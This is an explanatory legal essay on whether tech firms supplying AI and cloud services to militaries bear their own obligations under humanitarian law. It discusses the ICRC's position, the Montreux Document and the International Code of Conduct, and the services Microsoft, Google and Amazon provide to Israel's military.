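# Do technology companies whose AI serves militaries have their own obligations under humanitarian law?

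## Whom the law of war binds: the positions of the Red Cross and of governments

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and it also includes a large body of customary law. States wrote these rules chiefly with armies in mind. Armies now buy cloud storage, AI models and software that recommends targets from private companies, many of which serve civilian customers from the same infrastructure. If IHL binds those companies directly, a supplier can itself violate the law and cannot defend itself simply by saying that its customer chose the target. Otherwise, civilians depend on states to control both armies and their suppliers.

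*The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) cites estimates that world spending on military AI rose from about $4.6 billion in 2022 to more than $10 billion in 2025. In September 2025 the British government entered a partnership with the US software company Palantir that could bring up to £750 million of investment.

IHL places its main duties on the parties to a conflict, meaning the states and organised armed groups that are fighting. Jonathan Horowitz is a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and assists victims of war. In the podcast *IHL and Private Tech in Conflict, with Jonathan Horowitz* (Lostri, Horowitz and Patja, 2024), he explained the three principles that govern attacks. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and other military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. An object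 is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including verifying the target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

Sari and Evans apply these principles to a hypothetical case that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published in 2024. A commander uses an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and suggests actions for a human to decide on. The system recommends an airstrike without flagging the limits of its data on civilian movements. The commander follows the recommendation, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. In its commentary, the laboratory asks whether the commander or the developers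 are responsible. Sari and Evans conclude that the commander almost certainly broke the duties to verify the target and to refrain from a disproportionate attack, and that the software's poor design does not lessen that breach. They leave open whether the developers are also responsible.

### Four questions that the debate merges

For practical purposes, the law is settled on whether a company can be a party to a conflict. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, point out that no company can be a party to an international armed conflict, because such a conflict is by definition between states. In a non-international conflict, such as a civil war, a technology company could in principle become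 a party if it met the legal criteria for an armed group, but a firm that rents computing power to an army falls far short of those criteria.

The company's employees are in a different position, because IHL binds individuals directly when their acts take place in the context of an armed conflict and are associated with it. Greipl and colleagues expressly include employees of technology companies. Horowitz traces the criminal liability of civilians for war crimes to the Nuremberg trials. How close the connection to the conflict must be remains unsettled. An employee who runs a cyber operation for an army in wartime is plainly covered, but it is much harder to say whether IHL covers someone who trained an image classifier three years before the war.

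Lawyers disagree most about whether IHL binds the corporation as a legal person. Greipl and colleagues write that "in principle, IHL does not impose legal obligations directly on private technology companies". Sari and Evans argue that the duty to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them does not fall on companies, because companies have not joined the treaties. In support, they cite a 2013 judgment of the Versailles court of appeal in a suit against the companies Alstom and Veolia. *Environmental obligations of business entities during armed conflicts*, a 2024 article, argues instead that companies do bear duties derived from IHL, including duties not to harm the environment and to exercise due diligence. However, it also relies on other sources of international law and concedes that IHL does not address business activities directly. The better-supported answer today is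 that IHL does not bind the corporation as such, although national law can.

A company may also have a responsibility that no court enforces. Under two non-binding texts, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, businesses should respect the standards of IHL in armed conflict. This applies whether or not companies have their own obligations under IHL.

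The claim that "technology companies must comply with IHL" can therefore be true if it refers to a company's staff, doubtful if it refers to the corporation itself, and uncontroversial if it is meant as non-binding policy.

### The ICRC's reading

In November 2024 the ICRC issued *Private Businesses and Armed Conflict*, a guide for company lawyers and compliance officers. When it presented the guide with the Australian and French Red Cross societies, the ICRC wrote that IHL directly binds all individuals whose activities have a sufficient connection to an armed conflict. These can include company personnel, depending on what they do, so IHL can apply directly to a company's operations. Australian Red Cross's *How IHL is relevant* contrasts this with human rights initiatives, which are voluntary for businesses.

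This can be reconciled with the statement a year later that IHL in principle places no direct obligations on technology companies. A corporation acts only through people, so a rule that binds its engineers limits what it can lawfully have them do. If an employee breaches IHL, the breach is the employee's, and holding the corporation liable usually requires a basis in national law. The ICRC adds that liability can in some circumstances arise directly under international law.

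The ICRC advises businesses in general to commit publicly to respecting IHL, provide training, map the conflicts relevant to their business as part of risk analysis, set up procedures for dealing with violations, and promote respect for IHL among partners and customers, including governments. Greipl and colleagues advise technology companies more specifically to learn the relevant rules, train employees whose work relates to a conflict, and assess how their services expose staff, assets and customers to harm. They also recommend separating the infrastructure that armed forces use from the infrastructure that civilians use, where feasible. They concede that separation may be technically impossible or expensive, and that some of it has to be in place before a war begins.

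Most of this second set of measures protects people from attacks on the company, since an army's adversary may treat a data centre as a military objective and so harm civilians who rely on it. Much less of the advice concerns what the army does with the product. In April, Zhou (2026), a legal adviser at the ICRC, went somewhat further in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*. She warned companies that work closely with warring parties that they may face legal risks if their products facilitate violations, and called for policies and safeguards against contributing to them. In July, the ICRC's *Preventing ICT threats to civilian populations in times of armed conflict* (2026) restated the binding requirement that company staff respect the relevant rules of IHL whenever they operate in the context of a conflict. The requests that followed, including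 the one to separate military from civilian infrastructure, were addressed to states.

The same division appears in the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law, which six states and the ICRC launched in September 2024. Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC lead its work on digital technologies. They published a first draft outcome on 1 April 2026 after consultations that included technology companies. In a July statement at the UN, the ICRC described the forthcoming final document as guidance to help implement IHL obligations. In November the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced the initiative's wider results. Such guidance can clarify what existing duties require of states and individuals, but it cannot place new binding duties on corporations.

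### What governments say

Most states agree that IHL governs military AI. In Resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law, including IHL, applies at every stage of the life cycle of AI in the military domain. Sari and Evans report that 159 states voted in favour, two voted against and five abstained. But the resolution applies international law only to "matters governed by it", so it does not settle whom the law binds while a company is still designing a product.

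Governments mostly discuss their own duties under international humanitarian law (IHL). Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026) reported that the Global Initiative produced a declaration on 7 December on behalf of 133 states. Those states declared that military AI must remain under human control, stressed the responsibility of armed forces to uphold IHL, and identified implementation, rather than missing law, as the central problem. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its AI policy JSP 936, commits itself to complying with IHL and tells developers to get their own legal advice about the framework that applies to their product.

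None of these statements confines IHL to states, and other official positions suggest that it binds others too. In a pledge titled *Digital transformation, its use and impact in the context of IHL-related activities*, the EU and its member states recognised that technology companies increasingly risk taking part in cyber operations in armed conflict, and concluded from this that IHL needed to be implemented. Britain and almost 60 other states support the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military contractors, which restates that contractors' personnel must comply with IHL.

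Officials and scholars say that states, or the parties to a conflict, are *primarily* responsible. Horowitz says this of the warring parties, and Sari and Evans say it of states, adding that industry's obligations are more limited and mostly indirect. Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) come closest to the strict version, that IHL binds only states. A section heading in their 2026 post on the ICRC's blog reads "IHL applies to states, not industry", but the text beneath it reads "primarily to states". The qualifier matters because IHL also binds organised armed groups and individuals, so the strict version is legally wrong.

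Suppliers have an interest in the strict version, and their wording can favour it. Palantir accepts a responsibility to ensure that its products are "informed" by its customers' obligations under IHL. Sari and Evans observe that this is not necessarily a promise to ensure compliance. Palantir's wording also describes the obligations as the customers'.

### How state duties reach companies

Even if IHL does not bind the corporation, states must do certain things about it. The broadest source of such duties is Common Article 1, the article of the four Geneva Conventions under which states must respect the Conventions and "ensure respect" for them. Sari and Evans distinguish three readings of those last two words:

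- On the narrow reading, a state answers for its own organs and for those who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- On the middle reading, it must also secure respect by everyone within its jurisdiction, private companies included. The British government takes this view and rejects any duty to ensure respect by other states.
- On the broad reading, it must in addition take appropriate measures to prevent or end violations by other states. The International Court of Justice has endorsed this reading, but not all states accept it.

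Suppose a British firm sells targeting software to a foreign army. Under the narrow reading, Britain has no obligation unless the firm acts under British control. Under the middle reading, Britain must ensure that the firm and its staff respect IHL. The broad reading also covers the foreign army's conduct, so Britain might have to consider measures such as blocking the sale. Under all three readings, the duty is Britain's. Greipl and colleagues describe the obligation to prevent violations by private persons as one of conduct, meaning that a state must take all feasible measures but need not guarantee the result.

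When a company acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, international law treats the company's conduct as the state's own. This rule, called attribution, gives the company no duty of its own. Sari and Evans give the example of a firm that provides an AI platform and cloud services to the Ministry of Defence under a commercial contract. The ministry must make sure that anything the firm does under its direction complies with IHL, but the contract alone does not establish which of the firm's acts those are.

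National law can impose such an obligation. Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it a crime for anyone, in the UK or abroad, to commit a grave breach of the Conventions or help someone else commit one. Grave breaches include launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, so an employee of an AI supplier could face prosecution for aiding such an attack. Export controls apply to the company before delivery. The British government's criteria rule out a licence where there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL. These controls cover military AI software, but not sales to Britain's own forces.

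### The gap at the design stage

Nearly all of these rules concern the use of a system, but many decisions that shape its use come years earlier. The main exception is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty arises when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, and perhaps when it funds a private developer.

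Sari and Evans identify several limits to Article 36. It does not apply while a company develops a weapon independently of government. Britain must review a privately developed AI strike drone if it decides to buy one, but a decision-support system or a cloud service may fall outside the article because it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 also does not forbid anyone to develop or possess a weapon that no army could lawfully use. Some treaties ban particular weapons, such as cluster munitions. Outside such bans, Britain may design systems that it could never lawfully deploy, so it has no duty to stop industry from doing the same. No general international rule requires a firm to design only systems that armies can use lawfully.

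The danger is that lawyers see a product late, when the choice is between an expensive redesign and a generous interpretation of the law. Sari and Evans want the Ministry of Defence to work out what IHL requires of particular systems and tell companies early. They note that JSP 936 has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and that many small AI firms employ no lawyers. The ministry now leaves those firms to get their own legal advice, which is unlikely to give them the guidance they lack.

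Bruun and Goussac examine the proposal to ask industry for AI that is "lawful by design". Several states encouraged a design-stage approach in views they gave the UN Secretary-General in 2025. Bruun and Goussac agree that design matters, because companies choose the training data, the level of autonomy and the threshold at which software classifies something as a target. But they doubt that companies have the expertise, because they found few references to humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Anduril, Palantir, Helsing and Anthropic. This is weak evidence, since a company can employ specialists without advertising them, and Palantir's statement about its customers' obligations is a partial counterexample. Their stronger argument is that whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances and on the people using the system, so a well-designed product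 can still contribute to a violation. States must therefore keep the ability to test suppliers' claims themselves, through independent evaluation, legal review and contracts that require disclosure.

All of this is compatible with the ICRC's reading if "states, not industry" is advice to governments about whom to rely on. As a description of who has obligations, the phrase leaves out company staff. If a company's engineers adjust a classification threshold for an army during a war, to support ongoing operations, their work may well be connected closely enough to the conflict for IHL to bind them personally, whatever the army's own duties. If they set the same threshold in peacetime, for a product with no buyer yet, they would probably fall outside the ICRC's test. Sari and Evans also find almost no rules for the company at that stage.

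## Whether the standards for private military contractors fit AI and cloud firms

Long before armies bought AI, the same question arose about the guards and technicians they hired. In his July 2025 post *AI Broke the Code*, the law professor Asaf Lubin recalls the best-known case. In September 2007, guards from the US company Blackwater killed seventeen Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Two sets of standards date from those years: the Montreux Document, which addresses states, and the International Code of Conduct (ICoC), which companies join. Several authors now want to extend one or the other to AI suppliers.

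### The Montreux Document

Switzerland and the ICRC began the process that produced the Montreux Document in early 2006. Seventeen states, including the United States, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, took part and agreed on the text in Montreux in September 2008. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA, *The Montreux Document*), 61 states and three international organisations now support the document, which companies cannot join.

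*The Montreux Document* (2009), which the ICRC published with commentary, defines a private military and security company (PMSC) as any private business that provides military or security services, "irrespective of how they describe themselves". These services include, but are not limited to, armed guarding, operating or maintaining weapons systems, holding prisoners, and advising or training local forces.

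The Montreux Document classifies states by their relation to the company. If France hires an American firm to guard convoys in Mali, France is the contracting state, Mali the territorial state and the United States the home state. All three must, within their power, ensure that the firm respects IHL. They must not encourage or assist violations by its staff, and must take measures to prevent and suppress them. France must also ensure that the guards know their obligations and are suitably trained. France is responsible for the guards' conduct if that conduct is legally attributable to it, but signing the contract is not enough to make it so.

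Private military companies must comply with the IHL "imposed upon them by applicable national law", while their staff must comply with IHL directly, whatever their status. The ICRC now makes the same distinction between company and employee for technology companies. Directors and managers can be criminally liable for crimes by staff under their effective authority and control if they failed to control those staff properly.

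The obligations listed in the Montreux Document already exist in law. Its preface rules out any reading that would create new ones, and the good practices in its second part are optional even for the states that support it. Extending the document to AI suppliers would therefore clarify the existing obligations of governments and company staff, but it would not by itself bind any company.

### The Code and its association

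A company takes on the ICoC by joining. The Code dates from 2010, and the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), established under Swiss law in 2013, oversees it. The association's members are companies, governments and civil society organisations. The current version, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), contains general commitments on human rights and IHL, followed by detailed rules on the use of force, detention, torture, trafficking and forced labour.

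ICoCA certifies that a member's systems and policies meet the Code, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *General Assembly of Intl. Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers'*, but a certificate does not guarantee how the member will behave in a particular operation. The association also monitors members, and its secretariat registers and follows up complaints under ICoCA's *Procédures relatives à la réception et au traitement des plaintes* (2020). The association can suspend or expel a member, though expulsion hurts a company only if its clients care about membership. Lubin points out that the association cannot compel evidence or issue binding decisions in disputes, and that it depends on states to write its standards into national rules.

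Membership has been small. According to Defence in Depth's *A step too far* (2022), it peaked at 115 companies and stood at 66 in December 2021, with another 32 affiliates.

### One contract under both texts

Suppose an American cloud provider hosts a system that recommends targets for an army fighting another state abroad. The provider posts four engineers with the unit that uses the system. They keep the software running, retrain the model when its accuracy drops and explain its scores to the analysts.

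The Montreux Document probably covers a company that explains an AI tool's scores to analysts and retrains its model, even if the company calls itself a technology firm. Explaining scores closely resembles advice and training, which the document lists as military and security services. Retraining the model counts as maintaining a weapons system, another listed service, only if the software is part of one, which is doubtful for a tool that only makes recommendations. Because the list is open, a government could treat the whole contract as a military service anyway.

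Paragraph 2 of the Montreux Document bars states from outsourcing tasks that IHL explicitly assigns to state agents, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. It does not list target recommendation as an example, so an army can probably contract a company's engineers to run a system that recommends targets. Under paragraph 3, the contracting state must ensure that the engineers receive training in IHL. Paragraph 7 covers when the engineers' acts are attributed to the state. If an officer orders an engineer to lower the score at which the system flags someone as a target, the act is attributed to the state because the engineer is following its instructions. Attribution is much less certain if the engineer makes the same change on their own initiative during routine retraining.

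The United States has the duties of a home state. The country where the unit is deployed is a territorial state, and a third country that houses the data centre may be one too, since the provider operates there.

Under paragraphs 24 to 26, the engineers are normally civilians, must comply with IHL and may face prosecution for war crimes. If they formally accompany the armed forces, they have prisoner-of-war status on capture. Engineers who participate directly in hostilities do not breach IHL merely by doing so, but the enemy may lawfully attack them for as long as they participate.

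It is hard to say whether their work amounts to direct participation. Yiokasti Mouratidi's July 2026 post, *Outsourcing Military AI to Private Tech Companies*, sets out the narrow test, under which an act must cause harm in one causal step or form an integral part of a coordinated military operation. She thinks maintenance of existing equipment may fall short of this. Even on a broader test, she finds a plausible case only for "forward deployed engineers", the group in this example. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of international law in cyberspace, records that its experts could not agree on a related case, in which someone supplies malware for attacks without knowing the precise target. An engineer who tunes the model for tonight's strikes is at greater risk of being judged a direct participant than one who replaces a failed server. The Montreux Document's first good practice is for states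 to weigh this risk before outsourcing the service.

The Code applies only to providers that have joined it. Its definition of security services includes "operational and logistical support for armed or security forces" and lists intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Mouratidi considers that military AI suppliers arguably fit this definition. The detailed rules on force and detention are mostly irrelevant to these suppliers, because their engineers do not carry weapons or hold prisoners.

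Three general commitments matter more. Article 21, which Vincent Bernard quotes in *Revisiting the International Regulation of Private Military and Security Companies*, requires members to respect the rights of people they "come into contact with", including privacy. It is unclear whether a company comes into contact with someone whose phone records its servers process. Article 23 bars members from citing national security to excuse an international crime. Article 25 requires members to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights law or IHL. This is the central clause for a company that hosts targeting software. If the company learned that the unit using the software was approving recommendations without verifying them, and kept the service running unchanged, it could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps.

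Without engineers, the provider no longer gives the advice and training that most easily bring it under the Montreux Document's definition of a private military and security company. It provides only hosting, which the definition's list of services does not mention. Its remaining staff work far from the fighting, and few of them could plausibly participate directly in hostilities. Officers also have fewer occasions to instruct them, so their conduct is less likely to be attributed to a state. The states must still ensure respect for IHL, and any employee whose work is closely enough connected to the conflict must still comply with it.

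Withdrawing the engineers changes almost nothing in the provider's formal position under the Code, because the definition and Article 25 depend on the service, regardless of where staff work. Withdrawal protects the engineers from attack, but it makes Article 25 harder to fulfil because the provider loses the people who could see how the unit used its product.

### Proposals to extend the rules

ICoCA's *Technology, Accountability and Governance* (2025) describes a workshop it held in March 2025, where experts found two possible gaps in the Code. The Code does not mention cloud providers or app developers, and its focus on the use of a service leaves out most of a product's development. The experts discussed a full revision and lighter alternatives, such as adding technical terms to existing articles or updating the indicators that measure compliance. They also questioned whether "chasing"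 technology companies and forcing them into the Code made sense. So far ICoCA has mostly helped its existing members, with a toolkit for the responsible use of technology and a July 2025 study of how the Code applies to advanced technologies, *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* (2025).

Lubin would go further and define security services by their effects. That would bring in cloud platforms, satellite operators and data centres whose customers use them for surveillance or targeting. He would also add duties for the design stage, where, he argues, thousands of choices shape how a tool later behaves and whether anyone can audit it. He finds some support in Article 25, which also covers goods and services "derived from" violations. On his reading, this might already justify making a company delete a model it trained on unlawfully gathered data.

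Bernard, who wrote ICoCA's study, suggests a legal review of new technology before deployment. The review would be modeled on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, but the duty would fall on companies instead of states. This would fill part of the gap at the design stage, though Bernard is thinking mainly of security firms that buy technology. In the hypothetical, the buyer is an army, which the Code does not cover, so the duty would make a difference only if it applied to the cloud provider as seller.

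After Iran struck Amazon data centres in March 2026, Anne-Marie Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) separately called for a process on military AI like the one that produced the Montreux Document, involving states, armed forces, companies and civil society. It would clarify provider responsibilities, the auditing of systems and the treatment of infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share. Buzatu also wants operational standards for human judgement, under which a person reviewing a recommendation would have access to its basis, a view of its uncertainty, enough time, the authority to refuse, and a traceable record. Commanders control the time and the authority, but the other three depend heavily on how the supplier builds the product. A text that clearly assigned responsibility for each would give engineers requirements to design to, although, like the Montreux Document, it could not compel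 them to comply.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is drafting voluntary guidelines addressed directly to industry, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, which it launched with the UN human rights office at a summit in Spain in February 2026. The framework is meant to cover design, data, testing and support after delivery, so it would reach the stage that the contractor standards mostly miss. Microsoft and Hitachi America are among the contributors, but contributing does not commit them to anything. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, October 2026) describes such a shared framework as vital for states. Companies know their systems best, but their participation could also let them steer international policy on military AI towards their own interests, a danger that SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military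 AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) examines.

A UN working group is negotiating an instrument on private military and security companies. Its March 2025 draft covered services including satellite surveillance, transfer of military technologies and technical support to armed forces, and Bernard thought this could include companies such as Palantir. The March 2026 draft has a shorter list but still includes intelligence and "other logistical and operational support" to armed forces, including in cyberspace. That wording fits the hypothetical provider with or without its engineers, so it is a better match than the Montreux definition.

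Privacy International's *Recommendations on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) would make the coverage explicit by adding "digital surveillance technologies" to the definition. The group also proposes data protection assessments and a new Article 11bis. The article would require states to control how PMSCs acquire and use surveillance technology, including AI tools, and to prohibit transfers to PMSCs of systems whose design or foreseeable use is incompatible with human rights law. It therefore covers the design of systems, but it refers to human rights law, not IHL. It also depends on domestic legislation, so even a binding instrument in this form would apply to companies only once states had passed the laws.

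### Does the comparison with contractors hold?

Lubin writes that the Code is "largely tethered to a kinetic paradigm of risk", built around armed people on the ground. The hypothetical shows that this is true of the rules on force and detention. But Article 25 is not about guns, and the Code's definition already covers intelligence support. The Code's focus on physical force is a reason to add rules for AI and cloud firms, but only a weak reason to discard the rules that already fit them.

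Mouratidi's more serious objection is that neither the contractor nor the conventional arms maker is a good model for how AI suppliers influence war. Suppliers choose data, software architecture and interfaces, and so shape what commanders see without using force themselves. They also stay involved after the sale, because models in current use do not update themselves and people must monitor and retrain them as the conflict changes. Some governments would prefer to do all maintenance themselves but admit that they lack the expertise. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) likewise expects some armed forces to rely on suppliers' advice while they use the systems.

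Posting technicians is not new. IBM reportedly sent 250 employees to Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to install and maintain data-processing equipment for the US military. Mouratidi thinks that early design decisions now matter more and are followed by continuous revision. Continuous revision makes an AI supplier more like a contractor, because the army is buying a service. The comparison fails for the early design decisions, so an extended Code would need the design duties that Lubin proposes.

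Voluntary membership is a harder problem to fix, because companies with something to hide can stay out. Governments could make membership a condition of military contracts, much as public buyers have rewarded certified security firms, but that depends on their bargaining power. A ministry can replace a guard company fairly easily, but Mouratidi doubts that governments still deal with the technology industry as equals.

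Governments might also use new company duties to excuse themselves. Bruun and Goussac warn that emphasizing lawful design could dilute states' responsibility. They trace the risk partly to industry's responsibilities being undefined, which is an argument for writing them down. The Montreux Document offers a model because, under its first paragraph, contracting states keep all their obligations when they outsource. Buzatu similarly wants supplier contracts to complement public law, not replace it.

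### Standards that need no membership

The UN Guiding Principles already apply to every business. The OECD Guidelines cover multinational companies operating in or from the countries that adhere to them. Each of those governments maintains a national contact point, which hears complaints and offers mediation. It cannot order compensation, but a cloud company can face a complaint even if it has not joined any association. Beyond what these two non-binding texts provide, the Code mainly adds certification, monitoring and detailed rules for security work.

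Both texts are based on due diligence, in which a company identifies the harm it may be involved in and acts on what it learns. The UN's guidance calls for heightened due diligence in war, which means examining the company's effects on the conflict as well as on individuals, and repeating the assessment as the fighting changes.

A cloud provider should start assessing risks before the sale by examining who is fighting, how the army has behaved, and what the system will do. Storing payroll records carries very different risks from ranking people as targets, even on the same servers. The provider should consult independent experts and, where possible, people who know the affected communities.

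The company then works out how it is connected to any likely harm. Under the Guiding Principles, a company may cause harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a customer. A provider that tunes a model to produce more targets, despite signs that the unit does not check them, may well be contributing, and should stop doing so and help to remedy the harm. A provider of general storage may only be linked, and should then use its leverage over the customer.

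The provider has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can exclude certain uses, require logs, reserve the right to audit use and suspend service, and design the system to display uncertainty, as Buzatu recommends. Once the system is in use, the provider should test whether these measures work, investigate credible reports of misuse and account publicly for what it has done. If the customer will not change, the provider should consider withdrawing, after weighing whether a sudden exit would hurt civilians, for example by shutting down a hospital that uses the same service.

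All these later steps require information. A host may have no access to encrypted files or to software that runs on the army's own servers, and secrecy rules may prevent it from asking. Microsoft ran into this limit when it reviewed its services to Israel's military. Billing records can show a sudden rise in computing use, but not whether an analyst checked a target.

A provider that can see little of how its systems are used still has this responsibility, because the purpose of due diligence is to find out. But it has to make the important decision at the start of the contract. If it knows that it will be unable to see how an army uses a targeting system, and the army refuses audits or logs, it has to judge the sale on the army's record and the system's function. If both suggest a serious risk of unlawful attacks, refusing the contract may be the only effective precaution left.

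## Microsoft, Google and Amazon as suppliers to Israel's military

By the end of 2021, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all had agreements with Israeli government bodies. The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The companies had therefore largely settled how much of their customers' work they could see, and what they could refuse, before anyone could ask about unlawful attacks in this war.

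### The services and the evidence for them

Microsoft (2025) confirmed in May that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, its Azure cloud platform and AI services, including translation. It said it also gave the government limited emergency help to rescue hostages in the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

The scale of the work is known mainly from leaked documents. Many of the figures appear in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which the digital rights group sent in May 2026 with Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), 7amleh and Fight for the Future. By the end of March 2024, the military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools was 64 times its September 2023 level. By July 2024, the data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled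 to more than 13.6 petabytes. Microsoft also reportedly gave intelligence units an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support, which matters legally because IHL can bind the individuals who provided it.

These figures show that Israel's military relied heavily on Microsoft during the war, but not what it used any one service for. The evidence for that comes from press reports. An Associated Press investigation, summarised by Fortune, found that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems. Sources in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told journalists that the military had used stored phone calls to identify bombing targets. None of these accounts connects a Microsoft service to a particular unlawful strike, and a criminal court would look for that connection.

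Microsoft replied that armies typically use their own software, or that of defence suppliers, for such operations, and that it had not provided such software to the ministry. Both this statement and the press reports can be true, because a commercial translation service can feed a targeting system that somebody else built. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli army's computing centre, said in July 2024 that civilian cloud services brought "very significant operational effectiveness" after the army's own systems had run out of capacity.

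The allegations against Amazon are more recent. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* relays a Guardian report of 16 November 2026. Citing leaked documents and military sources, the Guardian said that the military moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 to run facial recognition on images of Palestinians. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* treats the documents as alleged. According to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026), the Guardian also found that the military had told Amazon about this use.

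### Microsoft's position from May 2025 to June 2026

On 15 May 2025, Microsoft reported the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm, which included interviews with dozens of employees. The reviews found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. But they covered only part of the ministry's use of software and cloud services. Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in government clouds that other companies supplied.

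Twelve weeks later the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The lawyers reviewed Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, but not the military's files. Microsoft's records supported elements of the Guardian's report, including the military's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

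On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Smith based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and traced that rule to the company's long-standing commitment to privacy. He wrote that Microsoft is a company, not a government, and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". He did not say that any law required the cut-off, so on his account it was a commercial choice. Terms of service are promises that a customer makes to Microsoft, which can enforce, waive or rewrite them. The Palestinians whose calls the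 unit recorded would ordinarily have no claim under them.

Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance is stricter than IHL on that point, because IHL does not expressly ban mass surveillance. But the rule does not cover IHL's requirements that an army verify its targets and that its attacks be proportionate, and Smith announced no finding on either. In May, Microsoft had described its terms more broadly, as prohibiting any use that inflicts harm on people. Read literally, that would prohibit support for any attack, including a lawful one.

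The inquiry ended in June 2026 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised better human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous concerns. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that the company will also change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. The likely reason is that these employees may know what a customer is doing but be unable to tell Microsoft.

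In the summary, Microsoft aligned its human rights programme with the UN Guiding Principles and accepted a "responsibility to respect human rights". This goes further than Smith's email, but the Principles are not binding. Microsoft does not mention IHL or offer a remedy in the summary, nor does it say whether it contributed to harm in this case or was only linked to it through a customer.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that Microsoft's summary also leaves out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. Press reports in May said Microsoft had fired its general manager there. EFF objected that the public should not have to infer whether the investigation was the reason.

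### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon supply Israel under Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract from 2021 for cloud services and machine learning tools located in Israel. EFF calls it a contract with the Israeli military, but the finance ministry's announcement described the users as "the government, the defense establishment and others".

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported limits on Google's and Amazon's ability to refuse service to Israel, based on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents that include a final version of the contract. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract forbids the two companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches their terms of service. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* adds that they cannot suspend or withdraw access over such a breach. The documents also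 describe a "winking mechanism", a coded signal that alerts Israel to requests for its data. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

Google has said that Nimbus serves civilian ministries on its commercial cloud, that these customers agree to its terms of service, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. This could be accurate even if the leaked contract is genuine, because Google's terms may apply to Israel without Google being able to enforce them by cutting off service. If the contract is genuine, neither Google nor Amazon could do what Microsoft did in September 2025 without breaking it. But if national law made a particular service a crime, a promise to Israel to keep providing it would be no defence.

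Amazon's account of its own responsibility is harder to establish. It did not respond when the Guardian asked about a reported plan by Unit 8200 to move its intercepted calls to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the military did tell Amazon about the facial recognition, Amazon could not claim ignorance of that use, as a host that cannot see its customer's work might. But knowing that a customer runs facial recognition does not mean knowing that it will use the results to commit a crime.

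### Albanese's report on companies

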